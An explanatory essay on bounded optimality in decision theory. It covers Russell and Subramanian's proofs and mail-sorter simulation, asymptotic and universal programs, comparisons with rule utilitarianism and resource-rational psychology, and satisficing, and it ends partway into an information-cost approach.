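To prove that a particular program is bounded-optimal, one has to specify the task environment and the class of machines, give a method of constructing the program, and prove that the method works. Engineers follow much the same steps in optimal control theory, the study of how best to steer a physical system, but they usually assume that the controller computes instantly, whereas Russell and Subramanian take its computing time into account.

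"Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents" restricts the environment to separate episodes. Each episode ends with an action, after which the world resets at random, and the total utility is the sum of the utilities of all the episodes. The paper's example is a mail-sorting machine that reads the postcode on a letter and sends the letter to a bin. How it sorts one letter has no effect on which letter comes next, so a program that does better on the average letter does better overall.

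They then consider three kinds of time pressure:

- With a fixed deadline, an action has the same utility at any time up to a known moment and is useless afterwards.
- With a fixed time cost, each second of delay reduces utility by the same amount c, as when a taxi is waiting. This can hold only for a while, since utility has a lower limit.
- With a stochastic deadline, the agent knows only the probability of each possible deadline.

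When the deadline is stochastic, the 1995 proofs assume that a signal, or herald, tells the agent when the deadline has arrived and that the agent can still act in time. They don't cover cases without a herald, where an agent that keeps thinking risks missing the deadline altogether. For example, a researcher who keeps polishing a paper risks a rival publishing first.

The designer has a set of decision procedures, or rules, each of which recommends an action. Rule i takes tᵢ seconds and has quality qᵢ, the expected utility of acting on its recommendation at the start of the episode. A program is a fixed sequence of rules. The machine runs them in order until the deadline arrives or the sequence ends, then takes the action recommended by the finished rule with the highest quality.

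Russell and Subramanian use three rules as an example: r1 has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, r2 has quality 0.5 and takes 5, and r3 has quality 0.7 and takes 7.

With a fixed deadline, the best program runs only the highest-quality rule that can finish in time. If the deadline is at 6 seconds, that rule is r2. Running r1 first would make r2 miss the deadline.

With a fixed time cost of c per second, the best program is again a single rule, the one with the highest value of q − ct. When c is 0.05, r1 nets 0.10, r2 nets 0.25 and r3 nets 0.35, so r3 is best. All three rules produce 0.1 of quality per second, so r3, the slowest, is best whenever c is below 0.1, and all three give a net loss when c is above 0.1.

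### When the deadline is uncertain

With a stochastic deadline, a sequence can beat every single rule, because a quick rule provides an answer to fall back on while a slower one runs. Let Tᵢ be the time at which rule i in the sequence finishes, Qᵢ the best quality reached by then, and P(t) the probability that the deadline comes by time t. The value of a sequence s is:

V(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ · [P(Tᵢ₊₁) − P(Tᵢ)]

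The term in brackets is the probability that the deadline falls after rule i finishes but before the next rule does. For the last rule, P(Tᵢ₊₁) is set to 1.

Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time between 0 and 10 seconds. In the program r1r2, r1 finishes at 2 seconds and r2 at 7. The agent has an answer of quality 0.2 with probability 0.5 and one of quality 0.5 with probability 0.3, for a value of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running r2 alone also gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The formula gives these values for all seven programs worth considering, under three ranges of deadline:

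| Program | Deadline 0–6 s | Deadline 0–10 s | Deadline 0–20 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 0.133 | 0.160 | 0.180 |
| r2 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| r3 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.455 |
| r1r2 | 0.133 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| r1r3 | 0.133 | 0.210 | 0.455 |
| r2r3 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.455 |
| r1r2r3 | 0.133 | 0.250 | 0.435 |

No program is among the best in all three columns, so the bounded-optimal program depends on the environment even when the machine and the rules stay the same. A designer who expected deadlines of up to 10 seconds and chose r1r2 would lose about a sixth of the attainable value if the deadlines ranged up to 20 seconds.

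The many ties come from the equal rates of 0.1 per second. In the last column, putting r1 before r3 gives the agent an answer of quality 0.2 during the seven seconds that r3 takes, which adds 0.2 × 7/20 = 0.07. It also delays r3 by two seconds, which subtracts 0.7 × 2/20 = 0.07. If r1 had a quality of 0.3, the sequence r1r3 would score 0.49 and beat r3 alone.

With more rules, a designer cannot list every sequence. Russell and Subramanian first narrow the search by showing that some optimal sequence runs its rules in order of increasing quality, because the agent would never use a worse rule's answer once a better rule has finished. That leaves at most 2ⁿ sequences for n rules, which is still about a trillion for 40 rules. Adding a better rule at the end never hurts, since it runs only after the others have finished. So some optimal sequence ends with the best rule, as in each column of the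 table, where r3 comes last.

They find the best sequence by dynamic programming. Number the rules in order of quality, and let S(i, t) be the highest value of any sequence that ends with rule i at time t. Then:

S(i, t) = maxₖ { S(k, t − tᵢ) + (qᵢ − qₖ) · [1 − P(t)] }

The maximum is over the lower-quality rules k that could run just before rule i, plus the option of no earlier rule, for which qₖ and S are 0. Finishing rule i raises the quality of the agent's answer from qₖ to qᵢ, but this counts only if the rule finishes before the deadline. For deadlines between 0 and 20 seconds, S(1, 2) is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Adding r3, which finishes at 9 seconds, gives S(3, 9) = 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.455, which matches the table.

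If n rules have running times that add up to L, the method fills in about n × L entries and compares up to n earlier rules for each, so it takes time proportional to n²L. For 40 rules that take 1, 2, 3, ..., 40 seconds, L is 820 and n²L is about 1.3 million, compared with a trillion sequences.

The dependence on L is a weakness, because measuring time in milliseconds rather than seconds makes L a thousand times larger. A rounding method finds a nearly optimal sequence with less computation. Some distributions also allow faster exact methods. If the deadline is uniform over a period longer than L, or follows an exponential distribution, finding an optimal sequence takes time proportional to n². Russell and Subramanian could not prove that the general problem is hard, but they report a 1994 result by John Binder that an algorithm which can only look up individual values of P(t) sometimes needs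 exponentially many of them.

### The simulated mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian tested the method on a simulated mail sorter. The real machine that inspired it read postcodes with a single neural network on a chip. In the simulation, they assumed that a network running for t seconds reads a postcode correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t). This probability is 59% after one second, 83% after two and 99% after five, so networks that run for longer than about six seconds are hardly any more accurate. They used 40 networks, with running times of 1 to 40 seconds.

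A correctly sorted letter has a utility of 1 and a misread one 0. The machine can also send a letter to a reject bin, which takes no computing time. A letter still in the machine when the next one arrives would jam it, but the machine gets a warning before each arrival, so it can always clear the current letter first. The time until the next letter varies around an average, following a Poisson distribution.

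They compared four policies: the optimal sequence of networks, the best single network, the network that would finish before the next letter 50% of the time, and the one that would finish 90% of the time. The three single-network policies rejected a letter if the network did not finish in time.

Both the optimal sequence and the best single network achieved their highest utility per second at about 6 letters a minute, where the sequence was about 7% better. The sequence still did better when letters arrived more slowly, because it rejected fewer of them. The 90% policy did badly when letters came every three seconds or faster and caught up with the best single network at slower rates. The 50% policy matched the best single network only when letters came every two seconds or faster, and fell far behind when they came more than five seconds apart.

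Another test kept the average interval between arrivals at 20 seconds but varied the spread of the intervals. The sequence did about equally well whatever the spread, and its lead over the best single network grew as arrivals became less regular. Russell and Subramanian infer that a bounded agent in an unpredictable world should probably have several default responses of increasing sophistication.

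They stress that the 7% gain needs no extra computational resources. That is true of running time, but storing several networks presumably takes more memory than storing one. The gain also depends on the assumed accuracy curve, and no one measured it on real mail. The method does guarantee that no other sequence of these 40 networks would do better under the assumed conditions.

### Learning the rules

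So far the designer has known the quality of every rule, but a system usually has to learn both the rules and their qualities from experience. Russell and Subramanian suppose that a learning algorithm observes training episodes and produces one rule for each possible running time. They assume nothing about the environment's true pattern, a setting known as agnostic learning, so the algorithm only has to come close to the best rule in a given class.

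Two kinds of error can make the finished program worse than the optimum. Each learned rule may fall short of the best rule with the same running time by up to ε. The estimate of each rule's quality may also be wrong by up to ε_q, in which case the designer may put together the wrong sequence. The loss is then at most:

V(l_opt) − V(l) ≤ ε + 2ε_q

The proof compares the chosen program l with the sequence s that has the same running times as l_opt but uses the learned rules.

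1. The value of s is at most ε below that of l_opt, because the value of a sequence is a weighted average of the qualities of its rules.
2. The designer may underrate s by up to ε_q.
3. The designer chose l because its estimated value was at least as high as that of s, but this estimate may be too high by up to ε_q.

If ε is 0.02 and ε_q is 0.01, the program loses at most 0.04. The bound can fail if the training episodes were unrepresentative. If l_opt has m rules, and each exceeds its ε with probability at most δ and its ε_q with probability at most δ_q, Russell and Subramanian put the probability that the bound holds above 1 − m(δ + δ_q). With five rules and δ and δ_q both at 0.001, that probability is above 99%.

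For some classes of rules, the number of training episodes needed grows only polynomially with the complexity of the rules and the precision required. The theorem still assumes that the running times and the distribution of deadlines are known. Russell and Subramanian expected that they could cover those as well, and presented the result mainly to illustrate how learning can converge on a bounded-optimal design.

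### Asymptotic bounded optimality

Strict bounded optimality depends on small details of the program and the machine. If a programmer saves one instruction in a loop, the previous program may no longer be optimal, and a result for one processor may not hold for the next model. The theory of algorithms avoids the same problem by ignoring constant factors. It ranks a sorting method that takes n log n time above one that takes n² time, however carefully someone has tuned the slower method.

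Russell and Subramanian loosen their standard in the same way. Let n measure the complexity of an environment, and let V*(l, M, n, **E**) be the lowest value that program l achieves on machine M in any environment of complexity n. Write kM for a version of M that is k times faster. Then l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every other program l′ and every n above n₀:

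V*(l, kM, n, **E**) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, **E**)

They describe such a program as "basically along the right lines", since it needs only a faster machine to match any rival in the worst case. The same constant k must work for all rivals and all large n. One variant gives the program k times more memory instead of a faster machine, and another uses average performance instead of the worst case.

The definition makes the machine k times faster instead of giving the program k times as long, because a real-time program determines its own running time. Allowing more time would change the task, since the patient would keep getting worse or the next letter would arrive. In ordinary algorithm theory, a machine k times faster is equivalent to k times as much time.

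Classical optimality is a special case of asymptotic bounded optimality. Suppose a program earns a positive reward for a correct answer, with more for a faster one, and nothing for a wrong answer. An algorithm is classically optimal if, for some constant k, its worst-case running time on large inputs is at most k times that of any other correct algorithm. On a machine k times faster, it therefore finishes at least as soon as its rival does on the original machine, and earns at least as much. The converse also holds, so the two properties are equivalent on such tasks.

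A sorting method that takes n² steps is not asymptotically bounded-optimal, because no constant speed-up lets it keep pace with an n log n method as the number of items grows. For a million items, n² is about 50,000 times n log₂ n, and for a billion items it is about 33 million times n log₂ n. A version of the n log n method that wastes half its steps is still asymptotically bounded-optimal, because doubling the machine's speed makes up for the waste.

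### Universal programs

A program can be asymptotically bounded-optimal under one kind of time pressure and perform poorly under another. Russell and Subramanian therefore look for a universal program, which is asymptotically bounded-optimal for every utility function in a family. The functions in a family rank actions in the same order and differ only in how utility depends on time. For example, utility might depend on meeting a deadline in one function and fall with every second in another.

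They build universal programs with the doubling schedule that turns contract algorithms into interruptible ones. A universal program runs a series of programs, each the best for a fixed deadline, with deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. Of the three rules above, none fits within 1 second, r1 is best for 2 and 4 seconds, and r3 is best for 8. The universal program therefore runs r1, then r1 again, then r3.

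The comparison runs the universal program on a machine four times as fast as the one running r1r2. On the faster machine, r1 takes 0.5 seconds and r3 takes 1.75. The universal program reaches a quality of 0.2 after 0.5 seconds and 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. On the ordinary machine, r1r2 reaches 0.2 after 2 seconds and 0.5 after 7, so the universal program's answer is never worse at any given time. If the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10 seconds, the universal program scores about 0.55 on average, and r1r2 scores 0.25.

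Most of that lead comes from the hardware. On the ordinary machine, the universal program finishes r3 only after 11 seconds and scores 0.16, below the 0.25 of r1r2. Even if the designer removes the pointless repeat of r1, it scores only 0.21. On the fast machine, r3 alone would score 0.58, slightly more than the universal program. A designer who knows the distribution of deadlines should therefore use the program made for it. The universal program is for designers who don't know the distribution, and the theorem guarantees that a machine four times as fast will make up for what they lose by using it.

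The factor is 4 only if the parts are strictly optimal. If the part for the j-th deadline is asymptotically optimal with constant kⱼ, the universal program needs a machine faster by a factor of 4 times the largest kⱼ. For example, if each part needs a machine 10 times faster, the universal program needs one 40 times faster.

The program also needs a rule for when to stop. With a herald, it stops when the deadline arrives, but a fixed time cost gives no such signal, and the right moment depends on c. Russell and Subramanian solve this by giving the program an aspiration level, a quality at which it stops and acts. In the example with a cost of 0.05 per second, the best ordinary program runs r3 and acts after 7 seconds on an answer of quality 0.7. A universal program with an aspiration level of 0.7 stops after 2.75 seconds on the fast machine. But to set that level, the designer must know what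 quality a good program for that particular cost would reach, so the program is not fully universal in this case.

They also built universal programs for the mail sorter. On a machine four times faster, these programs achieved higher throughput and accuracy than the optimal sequences did on the ordinary machine, at every arrival rate tested.

### How far the proofs reach

The proofs cover very simple agents. The rules are black boxes in a fixed order, no rule can use what another has found, and the agent forgets everything at the end of each episode. Most programs do not work this way. A chess program, for example, uses the results of a shallow search to guide a deeper one. Russell and Subramanian expected strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve when the designer can choose from a larger space of programs, and they were more hopeful about the asymptotic version.

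That version also has a weakness, because the definition sets no limit on k. A program would qualify even if it needed a machine a billion times faster to match its rivals, which would make it useless in practice. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with an asymptotically bounded-optimal program for a non-trivial task "unless k were enormous". Algorithm theorists face the same risk, but the constants in their field are often small, which nobody can assume for agents in general. Russell and Subramanian speculate that good designs will remain good over a fair range of speeds and environments if the machine is neither so small that a slight change in speed alters the best design nor so powerful that it can compute the ideal decision.

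In these results, learning takes place outside the agent. A learning algorithm produces the rules, the designer arranges them, and the finished program does not change. An agent that learns while it acts has to divide its time and memory between the two. If its program is too small to hold everything useful, there may be no stable best design, and the agent will have to keep rewriting itself as parts become obsolete. What it learns may also change the situations it later meets, whereas the learning theorem relies on all episodes coming from the same distribution.

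Russell and Subramanian themselves went slightly beyond such simple agents. Using Zilberstein's results on dividing time among components, they extended the construction of universal programs to systems in which one component uses the output of another. The resulting system is optimal only among the possible ways of combining those components. They also proposed studying the best search algorithms that decide at each step what to examine next. Hay and colleagues later studied that kind of problem and proved when an optimal policy for choosing computations must stop, but they penalized the policy only for the computations it runs, not for the time it takes to choose them.

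By 2021, Hüllermeier and colleagues were applying the definition to automated machine learning, in which a program searches for a learning algorithm and settings that suit a given dataset. Most such tools repeatedly propose, train and test candidates within a time limit. Some also make decisions about the search itself. Auto-sklearn begins with candidates that worked well on earlier data, and ML-Plan decides when to stop looking for new candidates and re-examine the most promising ones. Hüllermeier and colleagues had the impression that none of these tools manages its resources in a provably optimal way.

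## What bounded optimality keeps from expected utility and what it gives up

Bounded optimality changes only the set of options in the expected-utility formula. A single utility function still scores whole histories, so the scores can reflect tradeoffs between speed and accuracy, or between a loss today and a gain next year. The designer still averages those scores over the possible environments and seeks the highest average, whereas Simon's decision-makers stop at the first option that is good enough.

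In the encyclopedia article *Bounded Rationality*, Doyle (1997) describes bounded optimality as optimization over a limited set of alternatives. He relates it to Leonard Savage's observation that people have to frame decisions in "small worlds", which leave out most of the detail. There are many ways to weaken the ideal, and Doyle doubts that anyone will find a single right theory of bounded rationality.

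The best program a machine can run never scores higher than the best agent function, which is the perfectly rational one, and it matches that score only if some program on the machine produces an optimal function. Any shortfall is due to the machine's limits.

Bounded optimality keeps the four axioms too, but applies them to the designer. Running a program is a lottery whose outcomes are histories, and a designer who ranks programs by expected utility satisfies all four. The old disputes about expected utility also remain. Suppose one program always scores 0.70, while another scores 1 three times out of four and 0 otherwise. The formula ranks the second higher because its expected score is 0.75. A critic who thinks that a rational person may accept a lower average in exchange for certainty will object to this ranking as much as to a ranking of gambles.

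### Programs instead of acts

Perfect rationality requires every act to be the best one given the evidence. Bounded optimality evaluates only the program, so a bounded-optimal agent may act against its evidence. In the ward whose computer had room for only one treatment rule, the best program applied a rule suited to heart patients even to patients whose charts showed lung trouble.

Russell and Subramanian compare this with a shift in moral philosophy from act utilitarianism to rule utilitarianism. An act utilitarian judges each act by its consequences, and so should break a promise whenever that does even slightly more good. A rule utilitarian follows the general rule that has the best consequences, and keeps the promise if that rule requires it. Philosophers made this shift because of conflicts between what is rational for one person and what is rational for society, not because good acts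 are hard to compute, though some, such as Richard Brandt, later considered whether people of average intelligence could understand and use a moral rule.

A well-known objection to rule utilitarianism is that if breaking a rule would do more good in some case, a rule with an exception for that case is better, and after enough exceptions the rule requires the same acts as act utilitarianism. Bounded optimality has an answer because the machine limits the number of exceptions. If an exception for lung patients fits in memory and runs in time, the program with the exception scores higher, so the program without it is not bounded-optimal. If the exception does not fit, no available program treats both groups well.

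Russell and Subramanian see a closer parallel in Daniel Dennett's "Moral First Aid Manual" (1986), which compares whole decision procedures, using a philosophy department's PhD admissions as its example. Like Russell and Subramanian, Dennett concludes that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

Comparing programs instead of acts can also change the outcome of a game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If they know there will be 100 rounds, each does better by defecting in the last one, when the other can no longer retaliate. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either, and the same argument works back to the first round. They end with 100 points each, although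 steady cooperation would have given each of them 300.

In 1985 Abraham Neyman showed that players with limited memory can avoid this. He modeled each player as a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states. If that number is less than exponential in the number of rounds, there is an essentially cooperative equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by switching to another automaton of the permitted size. The simplest case is an automaton with fewer than 100 states, which cannot count to round 100 and so cannot wait until the last round to defect. Cooperating in the last round is still a mistake when that act is judged on its own. Russell and Subramanian call Neyman's finding essentially a bounded optimality result, with a limit on memory instead of speed.

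### Dependence on the machine and its problems

The best program depends on the machine, so two agents with the same evidence and the same goal may be right to act differently. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) gives the example of the Rubik's cube. A computer with a gigantic lookup table can solve any position in at most 20 moves. The fastest human solvers need around 50 because they can't hold such a table in their heads. Instead, they memorize a few dozen to a few hundred sequences of moves and work towards intermediate goals, such as finishing one side first.

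Philosophers disagree about whether such limits should change the standard or only excuse people who fall short of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* takes an example from Christopher Cherniak about the seemingly reasonable rule that nobody ought to hold inconsistent beliefs. An ultra-fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check 140 independent beliefs for consistency, because they can be true or false in about 1.4 × 10⁴² combinations. Some philosophers conclude that complete consistency is the wrong standard. Others keep it as an ideal, much as physicists begin with models that leave out friction, and say that better reasoners come closer to it.

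Bounded optimality changes the standard of rationality for a practical reason that chess illustrates. A program that searches every line of play to the end imitates the ideal reasoner more closely than any tournament program does, but it runs out of time and loses. Resemblance to the ideal procedure is therefore a poor guide to how well a program will perform. If "closer to the ideal" instead means a higher score, approximating the ideal is the same task as looking for the bounded-optimal program.

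The best program also depends on which problems the agent will meet, and Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, asks how to decide which problems to expect. In his example, an agent, Mary, has to make 100 predictions. For each one, she sees a list of numbers, guesses whether another value is 0 or 1, learns the answer, and gets one unit of utility if she was right. Exact Bayesian learning, in which she updates all her probabilities after each answer, would take too much computation. She could use one of several standard learning algorithms instead, but none is clearly best across domains. Even if we know how much computation Mary can do, we can't name her best program without a probability distribution over the patterns she might face.

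Expected-utility theory and bounded optimality both need probabilities. In Savage's version of expected-utility theory, they come from the agent's own preferences, while in bounded optimality they come from whoever evaluates the program. Two evaluators with different distributions can therefore disagree about whether the same program on the same machine is bounded-optimal, and the definition gives no way to decide between them.

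Das proposes to evaluate agents on the problems they would meet in real-world use. This is better than using an arbitrary set of test problems, but designers still have to guess which problems the agents will meet. Good results on one set of problems may also be weak evidence of how an agent will do on another. Das discusses a simulated contest by Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein in which a simple rule of thumb matched or beat more sophisticated statistical methods. He points out that such a rule must either be a better method of inference or contain information about the contest's environment. If it succeeded because of that information, it may do badly elsewhere.

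A bounded-optimal agent with several jobs may do none of them as well as its machine could if it had only that job. Das imagines an agent that manages someone's finances by trading stocks and bonds, maintaining bank accounts and paying the mortgage. Suppose its machine has 10 units of memory. The best trading program uses all 10 and earns 100. A simpler one earns 90 and uses only 6, which leaves room for a program that pays the bills and saves 30. The bounded-optimal agent runs the simpler trading program and the bill-paying program, for a total of 120. Someone who tested only its trading would conclude that it was not bounded-optimal. Das suggests that some human departures from decision theory may have the same explanation.

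### A standard for the designer

An agent that accepts expected-utility theory can, at least in principle, apply it to the decision it faces. The agent cannot use bounded optimality this way, because its program already determines what it will do. According to *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents*, calling an agent with limited resources rational describes how the agent relates to its designer.

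The agent generally can't tell whether it is bounded-optimal either, because it would have to compare its program with all the others while new problems kept arriving.

The designer must therefore do the search, which may be harder than any decision the agent will face. Das says this shifts the burden of rationality to the designer without removing it, but he finds it more sensible than asking the agent to optimize again for every decision, because the designer does the work only once. For example, if the search takes 1,000 hours and the program then makes 10 million decisions, the search averages about a third of a second per decision.

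The definition of bounded optimality ignores the time and computation needed to find the best program. A designer also has limited time and must decide when to stop searching, which is itself a metareasoning problem. Bounded optimality therefore ends the regress of reasoning about reasoning inside the agent, but leaves the same regress in the designer's work unaddressed.

Designers can still use the standard to compare programs. Das argues that a designer should choose whichever program does better given the same resources and the same beliefs about the problems ahead. He recommends the best program known so far, the one we would let control our own behaviour in that domain. This is a sensible rule for engineers, but the best known program may be far worse than the best possible one without anyone knowing.

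The utility function is also the designer's, and the agent need not contain a copy of it. Russell and Subramanian start from what an agent does and leave open whether it thinks. Their definition therefore covers the work of researchers such as the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who held that a system can do the right thing without planning or reasoning.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem starts with an agent's preferences and derives a utility function that describes them. Bounded optimality starts with the utility function instead, and the agent can have any preferences, or none, as long as its program scores well on that function.

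An agent may even do better with a utility function different from its designer's. The designer of a chess program wants points, 1 for a win and half for a draw. A program that cannot search to the end of the game would get little use from that function, because nearly every position it examines is unfinished. It does better by maximizing a score based on its pieces and the safety of its king, although the designer doesn't care about those for their own sake.

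### Choices that go in a circle

If an agent doesn't need to contain the utility function, its choices don't need to satisfy the axioms either. For example, an agent might repeatedly choose between two of three items, A, B and C, which its designer values at 3, 2 and 1. Its machine can store only "take left" or "take right".

| Left, right | Frequency | "Take left" gets | "Take right" gets | Perfect choice gets |
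|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 50% | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| B, C | 49% | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C, A | 1% | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | | 2.49 | 1.52 | 2.51 |

"Take left" is the bounded-optimal program. It loses only 0.02 per choice compared with perfect rationality, so a larger machine could improve on it by at most that much. But it chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. If these choices express preferences, they violate transitivity, and no utility function over the three items fits them. A designer who satisfies all four axioms would still install this program.

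The agent's choices are consistent if we assume it values whatever is on the left, but that utility function isn't the designer's. An observer also can't work out the designer's values from the agent's behaviour. If the designer valued B at 1 and C at 2, "take left" would still be the best program, with an average of 2.01 against 1.51, and the agent would still choose B over C.

The usual objection to circular choices, the money pump, applies to this agent. Suppose the agent holds A and a trader always places the new item on the left. The agent swaps A for C, C for B, and B for A, and pays a fee of 0.1 each time. It then has A again but is 0.3 poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

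Such a trader changes the agent's environment, and may change which program is best. "Take right" would refuse every trade, but it does worse by 0.97 in each ordinary choice. At these prices, it is the better program only if the trader completes more than about three circuits for every ordinary choice. If the trader completes fewer circuits than that, the best program for this machine is still one that the trader can exploit.

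Bounded optimality already counts the losses from circular choices, because Russell and Subramanian's environments respond to what the agent does. A trader who exploits those choices is part of the environment, and the trader's fees lower the program's score. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid circular choices when exploitation would cost it enough, but consistency is not a separate requirement. So circular choices by a language model would not by themselves show that it has a poor program.

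The objection is still a serious warning about the distribution. Traders look for agents they can exploit, so traders will become more common once "take left" is in use. A designer who estimated their frequency beforehand would have estimated too low.

### Whether every behaviour is optimal under some constraint

Psychologists have applied bounded optimality to people. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define a resource-rational mind as the one that would bring the highest expected utility over a lifetime, out of all the minds that are biologically feasible for a human brain. To study one decision at a time, they look for the mental procedure with the highest value of:

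E[u(result)] − E[cost]

The cost depends on how long the procedure takes, how much mental capacity it occupies, and what else the person could have done with that capacity. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, development and learning, rather than people themselves, have already solved this problem for most decisions, so these processes take the place of the designer. Because the processes are also limited, Lieder and Griffiths do not expect people to be perfectly resource-rational.

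The method has five steps. The analyst describes the problem that a mental ability solves, makes assumptions about the mind's basic operations and their costs, derives the best procedure, and compares its predictions with data. If the predictions are wrong, the analyst revises the assumptions and may then repeat the process.

The last step is open to the objection that any behaviour will eventually count as optimal. In one sense this is true, because every program is bounded-optimal on a machine that can run only that program. A single unknown cost can also be enough to make any choice optimal. Suppose someone decides in advance how many flats to view before renting one, and the values of flats are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n flats is worth n/(n + 1) on average, so the fourth viewing adds 0.05 and the fifth adds 0.033. Viewing four flats is optimal if each viewing costs between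 0.033 and 0.05, and viewing two is optimal if each costs between 0.083 and 0.167. Whatever number the person chooses, the analyst can find a cost that makes it optimal.

In a commentary on the article, Bates, Sims and Jacobs object that the approach does not restrict what counts as a constraint, so the constraints in different areas of psychology often have nothing in common. Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, objects to turning a method for building models into a claim that people really are resource-rational. For example, people tend to make too little use of probabilities that an experimenter has stated. An analyst can describe this as optimal choice by someone whose mind distorts the probabilities. But the analyst could give the same description if people represented the probabilities more accurately and then used a poor strategy.

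Some of the evidence is less open to this charge. In one experiment that Lieder and Griffiths describe, participants choose between several bets, each of which pays different amounts depending on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. Participants know how likely each colour is, but they must click on a covered box to see each payoff. When stakes are low and one colour is much more likely than the others, the best strategy, which a computer method derived, is to uncover payoffs for that colour only and take the first bet that pays enough ($0.22 in the case Lieder and Griffiths illustrate).

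To see why this works, suppose the most likely colour has a probability of 0.85 and no payoff is above $0.25. All the other colours together then add less than four cents to the expected value of a bet, which may not be worth the extra clicks.

Psychologists did not know of this strategy before the computer method produced it. A follow-up experiment confirmed that people use it, specifically for the kinds of problem in which it is bounded-optimal. This is better evidence than an explanation constructed after seeing the behaviour, although it concerns only one strategy in an artificial task.

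The method can also show that people fall short. In another kind of experiment, participants judge at their own pace whether more dots are moving left or right, and try to earn as many points per second as possible. They gather more evidence before answering than the best balance of speed and accuracy requires. In research on planning, Lieder and Griffiths report that people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time spent. People's planning steps agreed with the bounded-optimal strategy only about 55% of the time, so many of the other steps presumably did little harm.

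Lieder and Griffiths allow an analysis to end with such a gap if the analyst has made a reasonable attempt to model the constraints from the available evidence. An analyst who kept adding constraints until the gap disappeared would learn nothing about whether people are resource-rational. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, suggests that one reason to build optimal models is that systematic gaps between the model and real behaviour can reveal previously unknown limits.

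A separate dispute is whether resource-rationality is also a standard that people ought to meet. Colombo (2020), in *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, accepts the method but not the standard. Lieder and Griffiths are not entirely clear on this, since in their article they call bounded optimality a realistic normative standard but also say that resource rationality is not meant as a new standard for assessing human judgments. In their response to the commentaries, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) describe the approach as a methodological advance. The claim that people ought to meet the standard is hard to defend because the utility function is external. An engineer can state what a machine is for, but if evolution designed the human mind, that mind may be good at spreading genes and bad at getting people what they want.

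Researchers can test the claim that people are in fact resource-rational by measuring the constraints independently of the behaviour they are supposed to explain. Rahnev asks for models with every quantity fixed in advance, including how each participant distorts probabilities, and finds that very few studies test such models. In the example of the flats, an analyst could first use a different task to measure how much the person's time is worth. If a viewing turns out to cost 0.01, the best plan is to view nine flats, for a net value of 0.81. Someone who views four gets 0.76, about 94% of that, and is not resource-rational. The earlier analysis would have found a cost that made four optimal.

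## Other standards for reasoners with limited resources

To apply bounded optimality, a designer needs a distribution over problems and a way to search through the programs the machine can run. Other researchers have proposed standards that don't require finding a maximum, that penalize computation instead of fixing the hardware, or that judge an agent only by its long-run performance.

### Satisficing

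According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Herbert Simon proposed in 1955 to replace "economic man" with an agent whose choices are compatible with the information and computing power that organisms actually have. Simon's agent satisfices, which means that it looks at options one at a time and takes the first that reaches its aspiration level, the standard it considers good enough. In the simplest version, the agent ranks outcomes only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. It needs no probabilities and never compares all its options.

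Take the earlier example of someone viewing flats, whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and suppose each viewing costs 0.02. With an aspiration level of a, the search takes 1/(1 − a) viewings on average, and the accepted flat is worth (1 + a)/2 on average. The expected net value is therefore:

(1 + a)/2 − 0.02/(1 − a)

This is highest at a = 0.8, where the searcher views five flats on average and nets 0.80. With a level of 0.5 the searcher nets 0.71, and with 0.95 only about 0.58. A searcher who fixes the number of viewings in advance nets at most 0.74. No search rule beats an aspiration level of 0.8 here, so a satisficer with that level maximizes expected utility after search costs.

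But to calculate the right level, the searcher must know the cost of a viewing and how the values are distributed, and satisficing was supposed to make such knowledge unnecessary. Simon suggested instead that the level adjusts with experience, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are hard to find. Suppose the searcher starts at 0.95 and lowers the level by 0.05 after each rejected flat. The search then takes about 5.3 viewings and nets about 0.76, most of what the best level achieves. The adjustment matters more in a city where no flat is worth over 0.5. A searcher with a fixed level of 0.8 would never stop, while one who adjusts could accept a flat from the eleventh viewing on.

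Somebody also has to choose the size of the steps. Russell and Subramanian grant that researchers could calculate optimal aspiration levels for certain problems, but object that this work left the structure of the agent fixed. A designer who knows the optimal level still doesn't know whether the agent should view flats one by one or first rule out most of them from the advertisements. Russell and Subramanian therefore credit satisficing with describing how real people and firms behave, but find no general method in it for designing an agent.

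Many of Simon's followers would not count this as a failure. Ortega and colleagues say that the school of Gerd Gigerenzer and Reinhard Selten wants to replace general optimality principles with collections of simple heuristics. One reason is that finding the best search rule, taking into account all the resources used, can take more knowledge and calculation than the original choice. Another is that Simon cared about how people decide, which economists had left out when they began to model only what people choose.

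This is a good argument against telling people to optimize, but it does not settle how to judge a heuristic. The comparison of 0.76 with 0.80 above relies on expected utility even though the searcher doesn't use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes the standard for evaluating a judgment from the advice one should give. Peano's axioms are the standard for arithmetic, but nobody would use them to teach children to add. Similarly, a designer can recommend a heuristic and still use expected utility to score it.

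### A price on information

Ortega and colleagues keep the search for a maximum but change the quantity that the agent maximizes. Before deliberating, the agent would choose among its options with default probabilities p₀. Deliberation changes these to p, and the agent pays for the change. It picks the p with the highest value of:

E[U] − (1/β) · KL(p‖p₀)

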